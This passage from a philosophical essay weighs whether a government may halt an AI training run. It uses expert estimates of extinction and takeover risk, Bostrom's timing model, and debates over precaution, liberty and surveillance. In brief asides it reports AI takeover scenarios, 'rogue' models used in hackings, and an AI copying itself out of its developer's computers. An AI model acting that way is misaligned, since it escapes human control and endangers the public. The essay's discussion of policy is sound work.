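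A 1% risk is also much smaller than the risk of defeat that Britain faced in 1940, and it would not justify bombing a city. But Walzer's conditions are meant for the worst things a state can do, and a halt does not involve deliberately killing anyone. A government can have enough reason to make a company turn off its machines for a year even when the threat falls well short of a supreme emergency.

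Walzer's conditions for a supreme emergency are more useful as a guide to when coercion should end. In writing about nuclear deterrence, he said that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition, and the same could happen with AI if every new model might cause a catastrophe. Anyone who justifies a halt as an emergency measure should therefore want the order to expire unless officials can show that the danger continues.

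### Everyone who might ever live

The argument so far covers only people who are alive. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count future people too in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in today's most important choices, the effects on the distant future matter most, because so many people could live then. Their stakes-sensitivity argument, meant for readers who care about more than good outcomes, runs roughly as follows.

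1. Sometimes a great deal is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and acting would cost the agent comparatively little. In such a case, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today, such as where to give large sums of money, are like this.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option close to the best.
4. Most of what is at stake lies in the distant future, so the options close to the best overall are those close to the best for the distant future.

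Because of the condition about constraints in its first step, the argument implies that a philanthropist should pay for safety research, but not that a government should force a company to stop. That conclusion requires another premise, which threshold deontologists accept, that the stakes can be high enough to override a constraint.

The halt saves far more lives if future people count. One of the lowest estimates Greaves and MacAskill use for the number of people still to come is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. On that estimate, the halt saves 0.5% of 10¹⁴, or 500 billion future lives on average, which is 12,500 times the 40 million it saves among the living.

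The usual objection is that with numbers this large, no constraint would ever apply. On another of their estimates, there will be 10¹⁸ future people, so a measure that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves a million lives on average. If saving 1,000 lives is enough to justify torture, a government could justifiably torture an engineer to reduce the risk by that amount. It could also force a company to train a model that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing some other catastrophe.

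One reply is to ignore extremely small probabilities. This would exclude the torture case but not the example run, because 0.5% is not extremely small. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that. Another reply is that someone who is never born is not harmed, so her absence cannot help override anyone's rights. This would stop distant lives from outweighing every constraint. But it depends on a disputed view about population, since many people think the loss of all future generations is a large part of what would make extinction bad.

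### Only the people alive now

The case for the halt holds even if only living people count. The halt would save 40 million of them on average and cost $10 billion, or $250 a life. If a life is worth $10 million, the halt would be worth its cost even if it cut the risk of extinction by only one in 8 million, because that would save 1,000 lives on average, worth $10 billion in total.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for future generations, supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

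Overriding a right is supposed to require more than benefits that exceed the costs. Suppose that a government may override the company's right only if the benefit is at least 1,000 times the cost. Few safety rules would pass this test. To pass, the halt would have to cut the risk by at least one in 8,000, and it cuts the risk by one in 200, which is 40 times as much. The calculation leaves out the harm the delay does to patients, which could change the answer far more than the company's financial loss does.

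### What informed people think the risk is

All these results depend on the example's assumption of a 1% risk. In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave a much higher estimate for AI development as a whole. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

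Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now. A person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) adds in *Driverless* that Christiano considered this about as likely as not if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he did not equate a takeover with extinction.

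A few days later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was persuaded partly by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people shared this view.

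Other forecasters are less alarmed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and at 0.08% and 2% if progress was slow. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on that scale happened.

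In the best-known survey, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The results depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. People who attend such events are more likely to be worried already.

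O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3% prioritized existential risks. This does not contradict the earlier survey, since a researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. The answers also may not be representative. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its *FAQ* on survey methods that the response rate was 4% for the newer survey and 15% for its own.

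Individual experts disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

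AI models' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence.

Each figure is the risk over a forecast's whole period, not the risk of a single training run. For a rough estimate of what the figures imply, suppose that 50 large runs contribute equally to the risk in each period, and that halting one run costs $10 billion and halves its contribution. Suppose also that a takeover would kill half of humanity, and that the catastrophe in the panel's forecast would kill exactly 10%. Valuing each life at $10 million gives the following results.

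| Source of the estimate | Risk from one run | Lives a halt saves on average | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example run | 1% | 40 million | 40,000 |
| Christiano, 10% over one year, in Patel | 0.2% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress, to 2030 | 0.02% | 80,000 | 80 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress, to 2030 | 0.0016% | 6,400 | 6.4 |

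On all four estimates, the halt's benefits exceed its cost to the company, so somebody who cares only about costs and benefits could support it without deciding whether Christiano or the panel is right. But somebody who thinks the company's right requires a benefit 1,000 times the cost would support the halt on Christiano's estimate and oppose it on either of the panel's. So the disagreement about the size of the risk matters most to people who take developers' rights seriously. The assumption of equal shares is also unrealistic. A few of the most capable models probably carry most of the danger, which makes the case for halting them stronger than the table suggests and the case for halting the rest weaker.

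### When nobody trusts the numbers

One could reasonably distrust every number in that table. The precautionary principle is meant for such situations. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

This does not say how much evidence is enough or how much a precaution may cost. Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, the rule would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

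- The people deciding have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic threats and not just imaginable ones.

AI seems to meet the first and third conditions. LeCun would deny that it meets the fourth, but that position is hard to defend when so many AI researchers take extinction seriously. The second condition is the most doubtful, because patients waiting for new medicines care a great deal about what a model could add to their lives.

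The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that it also forbids precautions. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that action and inaction both carry risks, so a principle that bans whatever might cause serious harm bans both. Halting AI development, for example, might leave the world without a vaccine against a future pandemic or let a more reckless developer take the lead.

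Gardiner's conditions weaken this objection, because they allow maximin only when the cautious option has a worst outcome that people can accept. But the example run fails this test, since a 0.5% chance of extinction remains after the halt. Extinction is the worst outcome whether or not the government acts, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer the halt. One could amend the rule to prefer whatever makes the worst outcome less likely. Applying the amended rule would not require exact probabilities, just as one can know that a second lock makes a burglary less likely without knowing the burglary rate. But the government would have to be confident that a halt reduces the danger, and someone who fears the reckless rival will not have that confidence.

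A discussion in the journal *Philosophy of AI* treats the problem as one of burden of proof. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientists may never build extremely powerful systems, or humanity may ban them. If such systems appear, their goals may give them no reason to destroy people, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail.

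The chance of catastrophe is then the product of four probabilities, each the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For it to be 1%, as in the example run, one must be about 68% confident that each safeguard will work. The estimate is for all AI over a few thousand years, not for one model, and it includes outcomes in which people survive but can no longer direct their own lives. It still makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculation, because anyone who expects humanity to survive needs some account of how.

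In a reply to the paper, Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the method as reversing the usual reasoning. A decision-maker assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what might save it, whereas most people assume that humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it. That starting point resembles precaution, since it puts the burden of proof on the optimist. The multiplication fits less well with Gardiner's principle. If people can put reliable numbers on the four safeguards, his first condition fails and they can use cost-benefit analysis. If they cannot, multiplying four guesses will not make the answer reliable.

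Campaigners tend to argue from both the size of the stakes and the need for precaution. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) that nobody knows how to control AI far more competent than any human. He noted that many experts expected such systems within five years and that leading scientists warned they could cause extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Cappelen and his co-authors had suggested using any AI accidents to win support for a ban. Miotti would presumably answer that the next accident might be too large to learn from.

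Miotti's argument does not depend on developers having behaved badly, so it applies even to one with an excellent safety record. But he is calling for much more than a one-year halt. The kind of ban he wants, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of Congress introduced that month, would cover every developer and have no fixed end. It would cost far more than $10 billion, because it would indefinitely postpone whatever superintelligent systems could do for people. Its justification also depends on researchers not knowing how to control such systems. If they learned how, the danger that had overridden the developers' rights would be gone, and a government would need another reason to keep the ban.

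## The objection from lost benefits and unproven harm

If the government halts the example run, some people who need the new medicines will die waiting for them. So far, the only definite cost considered has been the company's $10 billion. If these patients have a complaint against the government, the halt wrongs far more people than a few shareholders. The company can also complain that the government is treating it as dangerous although it has hurt nobody.

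### A year of deaths

*The costs of caution*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, raises the first objection. About 150,000 people die every day, and advanced enough technology could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The post still favors much slower AI development, but argues that anyone who wants this should acknowledge the deaths that faster development might have prevented.

The halt in the example run saves 40 million lives on average, and about 62 million people die each year. So the halt loses more lives than it saves only if the AI would have prevented more than 40 million of those deaths, or roughly two thirds.

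Tristan Harris notes in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Even an AI that cured every cancer on the day it finished training would save only a quarter as many people in its first year as the halt does.

It would probably not work that fast. Emma Pierson's essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) points out that data on cancer come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer. But even if trials take eight years, a drug invented a year later because of a halt still reaches patients a year later. Slow trials reduce the harm of a halt only if they are already the bottleneck, with more promising drugs waiting than hospitals can test. Pierson, a computer scientist, gives some reason to think they are, because researchers have yet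 to make full use of the AI they have. For example, AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins very accurately but has not yet revolutionised drug development.

Deaths are also a crude measure, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. If people alive today have another 40 years left on average, 40 million deaths would take away 1.6 billion years of life. Suppose a cure would give each person who dies in an ordinary year another 15 years. Even if the AI saved all 62 million, they would gain only 930 million years, so the halt would save more years than it lost. That could change only if each person stood to gain at least 26 years.

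If the AI ended ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years to lose as a child, and the share of deaths that the AI must prevent would return to two thirds.

| What is counted | Saved by the halt | Lost if the AI would have prevented every death that year | Share of deaths the AI must prevent for the delay to cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 million | 62 million | 65% |
| Years of life, if each patient gains 15 | 1.6 billion | 0.9 billion | Impossible |
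| Years of life, if everyone could live another 1,400 | 56 billion | 87 billion | 65% |

Longer delays have to reduce the risk by more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent two thirds of all deaths, about 410 million people it would have saved would die during the delay. To make up for that, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about five percentage points. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimates of the risk could easily believe that it would, but someone who accepts the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably could not.

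### Bostrom's case for moving fast

This suggests that lost medicines outweigh the danger in the example run only if the AI would come close to ending death from disease and old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence would do this. He compares people deciding whether to build it to a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to build superintelligence are not safe. The patient's risk of dying on any particular day is small, but without an operation she will probably die within months. The operation might kill her during surgery or give her many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends partly on how much she values those years and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

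His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes, everyone could stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

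(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that it falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

But the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting. In his model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. The example run fits this model because its risk starts at 1% and halves in a year. With those numbers, the best choice in his model is to launch at once.

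During the one-year halt, 2.5% of people die, and each misses about 1,400 years of life, an average loss of 34 years for everyone alive. Halving the risk adds back about 7 years, and the year of waiting adds one more. So the halt shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 26 years.

But a death rate of 2.5% is much too high for a short delay. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom gets this rate by assuming, for simplicity, that people are equally likely to die in every year, when most people alive today will die decades from now. At the real rate of about 0.8%, an average of 11 years of life are lost to deaths during the halt and 8 are gained by waiting. The net loss is only about 3 years, and a starting risk of 1.5% instead of 1% would be enough to make the halt better.

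Even on Bostrom's own assumptions, a higher risk justifies waiting. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is about seven months for a starting risk of 5% and about two and a half years for 20%. The best delay is longest when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. If research is fast, the danger soon passes, and if it achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting.

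He then allows for people who care less about distant years, who expect life to be better after superintelligence, or who are cautious about risking the years they already have. He notes that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. When the risk is high, these changes sometimes move the best launch date by decades. If the risk is 1% and halves every year, launching at once is still best.

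Bostrom's most realistic calculations separate the time before anyone can build superintelligence from the time between building it and releasing it widely. Until the system exists, researchers can only practise on weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, quite quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. A month's pause after the system is built therefore reduces the risk much more than a month's pause earlier. Bostrom sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release.

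This would be a reason not to halt the example run partway through training, unless researchers can already learn a lot from the unfinished system. It is also a reason against halts of fixed length, because Bostrom finds that when nobody knows how dangerous a system is, it is better to keep testing, launch soon if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. A government that followed this advice would order a halt late, if at all, and use test results to decide when to lift it.

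Bostrom does not recommend such an order. He is more attracted to a voluntary pause by a leading developer that is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. He worries that a government's moratorium might come too early and discredit later ones, or might never end. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the moratorium, making progress more sudden when it ended.

He says that his calculations cover only people alive now and do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that counting only people alive now is the correct moral stance, only that it might be part of a more plausible one.

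### Whether people want the operation

These qualifications did not satisfy Häggström, whose argument about the taxi and the drawbridge appeared earlier. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he says that Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first and what he postponed to a future that may not come. His main objection is that Bostrom measures people's expected years of good life and pays too little attention to what they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

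One could reply that people are confused, and that on reflection they would want the longer expected life. Häggström regards this as paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes giving people a chance of radical life extension when it comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also notes that many people care about future generations, whom the calculations omit, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

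The charge of paternalism is fair against anyone who would launch superintelligence because a calculation shows that it is good for people, but it is less damaging to the objection from lost benefits. A patient with a year to live may want the gamble very much, and a government that halts the run overrides her preference too. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. But the patient in his comparison risks only her own life. People often accept a 1% chance of death to have an operation, but this does not give them the authority to accept that risk for everyone else in the hospital.

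### Whether a lost medicine is a harm

A critic of the paper pointed out that Bostrom's simplest calculation treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, but almost everyone would call the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that he had never said a 97% risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to progress.

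That answer brings back the distinction between killing and failing to save, which favours the halt. Some who want faster AI development reply that a halt does more than fail to save people. In an online debate about the paper, one of them imagined somebody holding a gun to a surgeon's head until the patient died. The gunman has clearly harmed the patient, but a surgeon who retires early has not harmed the people she might have treated. A halt is more like what the gunman did.

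But the surgeon in this example endangers nobody else. Suppose that her equipment has a 1% chance of exploding and killing all 1,000 people in the hospital, who have not agreed to the risk. A guard who stops her does not seem to wrong the patient, even if the patient dies, because nobody has a claim to be rescued by such means. Even if the equipment would save 15 patients, which is more than the ten deaths expected from the risk of an explosion, it still seems wrong to switch it on without asking the others.

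How much a lost medicine counts against a halt depends on why one supports the halt. People who appeal to the rights of those at risk can say that the patients lose something they were never entitled to. People who appeal to the size of the stakes cannot say this, because if the government may override a company's rights when 40 million lives are at stake, it must count the patients' lives in the same total. An AI that could end ageing might then save enough lives to make the halt unjustified.

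They could restore it by counting future people. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. On the lowest estimate used earlier, the halt saves 500 billion future lives on average, far more than the number of people who die in a year. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objects that people almost never reason like this outside debates about AI, and he defends faster development because it would benefit the billions of people alive today. He has a point about ordinary practice, since health ministries don't weigh a new drug by its effects over the next billion years. But ordinary drugs don't carry a risk of human extinction, as AI may.

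### Who has to prove what

The company's own complaint begins from the presumption, which most liberals accept, that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict liberty. John Stuart Mill stated it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). For example, a council that wants to close a woman's bakery has to give a good reason, and she does not have to prove that baking is harmless before she opens it.

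This presumption decides who wins if nobody can show anything, but it doesn't settle what the government has to show. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows society to intervene when there is "a definite risk of damage", before any damage occurs. By that standard, the government in the example run has to establish the 1% risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the AI will kill anyone. It couldn't prove that, since the AI probably won't.

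Outside the example, people disagree about how large the risk is. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarizes an article by Daniel Castro. He argues that proposed bans rest on speculation, and that today's AI systems are powerful tools, not autonomous threats. He proposes that governments instead monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

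A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, answers this objection by comparing superintelligence with the first nuclear weapon test. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. The commentary argues that leading AI scientists have made no similar calculation showing that the risk of superintelligence is negligible. They warn instead that nobody knows how to control such a system.

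The example has some force because the scientists who wanted to run the test calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere, instead of leaving others to prove that it would. The physicist Max Tegmark draws a similar comparison with drugs, according to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, since a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But a drug company may usually make a new compound in its laboratory before it has approval to sell it. The comparison therefore supports restrictions on releasing AI more clearly than restrictions on training it. It would support both if an AI could do serious damage before its release, for example by copying itself out of the company's computers.

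Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, relies on AI companies' own admission that they may be unable to control their models, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. A company that has said this in public can hardly dismiss the danger as imaginary. The sponsors also cite recent hackings involving "rogue" models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026), so it is no longer quite true that AI has harmed nobody. But a network break-in is weak evidence that a particular training run has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a developer whose models were not involved can fairly ask why it should stop.

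### Freedom to research and to own

Developers may also claim two liberties. The first is freedom of research, which Castro appeals to when he says that a ban would break with America's tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. This freedom matters because people need it to find out whether governments and companies are telling them the truth, and because officials are bad at guessing which research will prove useful. But it has never included a right to use any equipment one likes. A medical researcher may think and write what she likes about a new drug, but she may not inject it into strangers. Halting the example run would stop the machines and leave the engineers free to think, publish and argue.

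Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, go further and defend restricting the research itself in *Why a research ban?*. They note that a single paper in 2017 described the algorithm that made modern language models practical. If further discoveries let people train dangerous AI on home computers, governments would need much more intrusive measures, which would also fail sooner. They call this very bad news and concede that no law can keep scientists from thinking. Their reasoning may be correct, but the claim of research freedom is much stronger here, because the government would be suppressing ideas to prevent somebody else from misusing them. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a pause, even one lasting years, but thinks that a permanent ban on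 research by one country goes too far.

The second liberty is the use of one's own property. The company owns its chips, which gives it a strong claim against people who would take them or use them without permission, but a much weaker claim to use them in ways that endanger others. Owning a car does not entitle anyone to drive it at full speed past a school. The property objection is stronger when a government seizes the chips or keeps them idle until they lose most of their value. Even then, it may be a better argument for compensating the company than for leaving it alone.

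### Punishing developers for what AI might do

Del Schlangen made several of these complaints in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. He objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban AI systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. It covers any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can do this. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already have. Schlangen adds that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

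A general principle of "no punishment before harm" would rule out many ordinary laws. The police may arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in many American states, makes it a crime to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death, even if no one is hurt. It is not unusual for such an offence to cover recklessness, because people who endanger others seldom mean to hurt them.

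The comparison with developers is only partly apt. Someone is reckless under the Model Penal Code if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A man who races through a town for fun has no justification for the danger he creates, but an ambulance driver may be justified in going just as fast. Developers who expect to cure diseases see themselves as being like the ambulance driver. A court would have to weigh those benefits against the risk, which raises again the dispute about the 40 million and the 62 million.

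Drunk driving is also a familiar danger. Millions of past journeys show how much alcohol increases the chance of a crash, and in most American states the legal blood alcohol limit is 0.08%, which a driver can check before setting off. No comparable record exists for AI, and an engineer cannot measure whether a system "could lead to" superintelligence. This difference is the strongest part of Schlangen's case. A legislature could largely address it by replacing "could lead to" with specific tests that a developer can run in advance, although any such test might miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones.

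The bill's maximum prison sentence is also 20 times the one-year maximum for reckless endangerment under the Model Penal Code. One could defend the difference by citing the number of lives at stake, but long sentences are hard to justify for people who honestly disagreed with the government about an uncertain risk.

But a halt need not punish anyone. A harbour master who suspects that a ship's hull is unsound may keep the ship in port without accusing the captain of a crime, and he needs less evidence to do this than a court would need to imprison the captain. He should also inspect the hull promptly and let the ship go if it is sound.

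## The objection from the power that enforcement creates

Some people oppose coercing AI developers because they fear what a government could do to everybody else once it had the means to stop any large computer. They may agree that AI is dangerous and that no company has a right to train whatever it likes. A harbour master who may keep any ship in port on suspicion has a similar power over every captain who needs to sail. He can use it to find rotten hulls, but also to collect bribes or to ruin captains who back his political opponents.

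The more power it would take to keep people safe, the more this fear is justified. Two philosophers have argued that it might take a great deal.

### Why the world might need much stronger policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

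His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop, almost without fail, a small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
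- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change people's motives, so a general solution would have to change policing and global governance. To show what very intensive policing might look like, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and that software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. A strong international body could provide the global governance, but in theory so could one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else.

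Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and concludes only that it gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true. One commenter discussing the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this. Bostrom also concedes that despots could use surveillance to crush rebellions, that an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and that a captured world government might never let anyone try a better system.

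The philosopher Michael Huemer had long thought that there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, but he found one that troubled him. Huemer (2020) presents it in *The Case for Tyranny*, a blog post whose title he admits he chose to attract readers.

1. Extinction would cost so many future lives that even a one-in-a-million chance of it matters, as it does on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates.
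2. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn nearly all of it to harm. Eventually one person will be able to destroy everything.
3. Among 8 billion people, somebody will want to.
4. Restricting only the most dangerous technologies will not be enough, because nobody can foresee them all. Defences will not be enough either, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
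5. So everyone, government officials included, may have to live under constant monitoring.

Huemer did not welcome this conclusion, and he asked his readers to suggest something better.

### Where critics break the arguments

According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of an early step in the argument, that technology is making the world more vulnerable to destruction by lone individuals. He also warns against relying too heavily on governance. One of Huemer's readers similarly suggested that humanity might spread to other planets before anyone could kill everyone. Huemer replied that world-destroying weapons look much closer than permanent settlements in space, which seems right.

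His last step is easier to attack. Another reader pointed out that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group to ruin whole peoples, so it is an existential risk too. Huemer agreed, but said that this left open how to deal with dangerous individuals. The reader answered that there might be no good solution, and that a stronger state could be worse than doing nothing. The reader is correct as a matter of logic, because even if monitoring everyone is the only way to stop lone destroyers, it might still leave people in more danger overall.

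Huemer's third premise also counts against his conclusion. If somebody among 8 billion people is bound to misuse a weapon, some of the officials who run the monitoring are likely to misuse their power too. A defender of Huemer could reply that corrupt officials usually want to rule people, not kill them all, so tyranny leaves survivors who may one day overthrow it. But that defence is much weaker if constant monitoring makes rebellion impossible.

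Both arguments lead to universal surveillance because they concern a weapon that anyone could build at home. The example training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large building, so a government can stop it without making everyone wear a camera. Bostrom treats such cases separately. In a note, he gives the race to build superintelligence as an example of a danger created by a few powerful parties under pressure to take risks, and he thinks the main remedy is better coordination between them. So someone can reject Huemer's conclusion and still support a halt, as long as dangerous training remains expensive and easy to detect.

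### When a halt makes things worse

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a writer who goes by thedavidsj argues that even controls on large computers could be too dangerous. He says he is an expert on the computing work involved in AI and played a leading part in advising the US government on its chip export controls. He objects to the common claim that the world must choose between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Some proposals would control the world's whole supply of computing power, which would give whoever ran the system great power over everyone else. They might use it to make their rule permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening. He thinks the resulting society could be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering and very little freedom.

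People who favour these controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already restrict. thedavidsj replies that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without watching what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and he spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones without invading everyone else's privacy. He concluded that there probably wasn't one. He still accepts some export controls, and rules that require chip sellers to know their customers.

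*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on the website of the AI group fast.ai in 2023, made a similar argument before the disputes of 2026. It warned that rules on developing models, as opposed to using them, could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society, and that such rules might be impossible to undo.

The example run makes it possible to say how large this danger would have to be. The halt cuts the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose that enforcing it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *q* percentage points, and that tyranny is *b* times as bad as extinction. Leaving all other costs aside, the halt does more harm than good on average if

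*q* × *b* > 0.5.

| How bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction (*b*) | Rise in the chance of tyranny that cancels out the halt (*q*) |
|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 5 points |
| Half as bad | 1 point |
| Equally bad | 0.5 points |
| Twice as bad, as thedavidsj's worry might suggest | 0.25 points |

Counting future people settled the comparison in favour of the halt when the halt meant losing $10 billion or a year of medicines. It does not settle it here, because a permanent tyranny would harm future people too, so counting them increases both the harm the halt could do and the harm it could prevent. The comparison therefore depends on whether lives under the tyranny would still be worth living.

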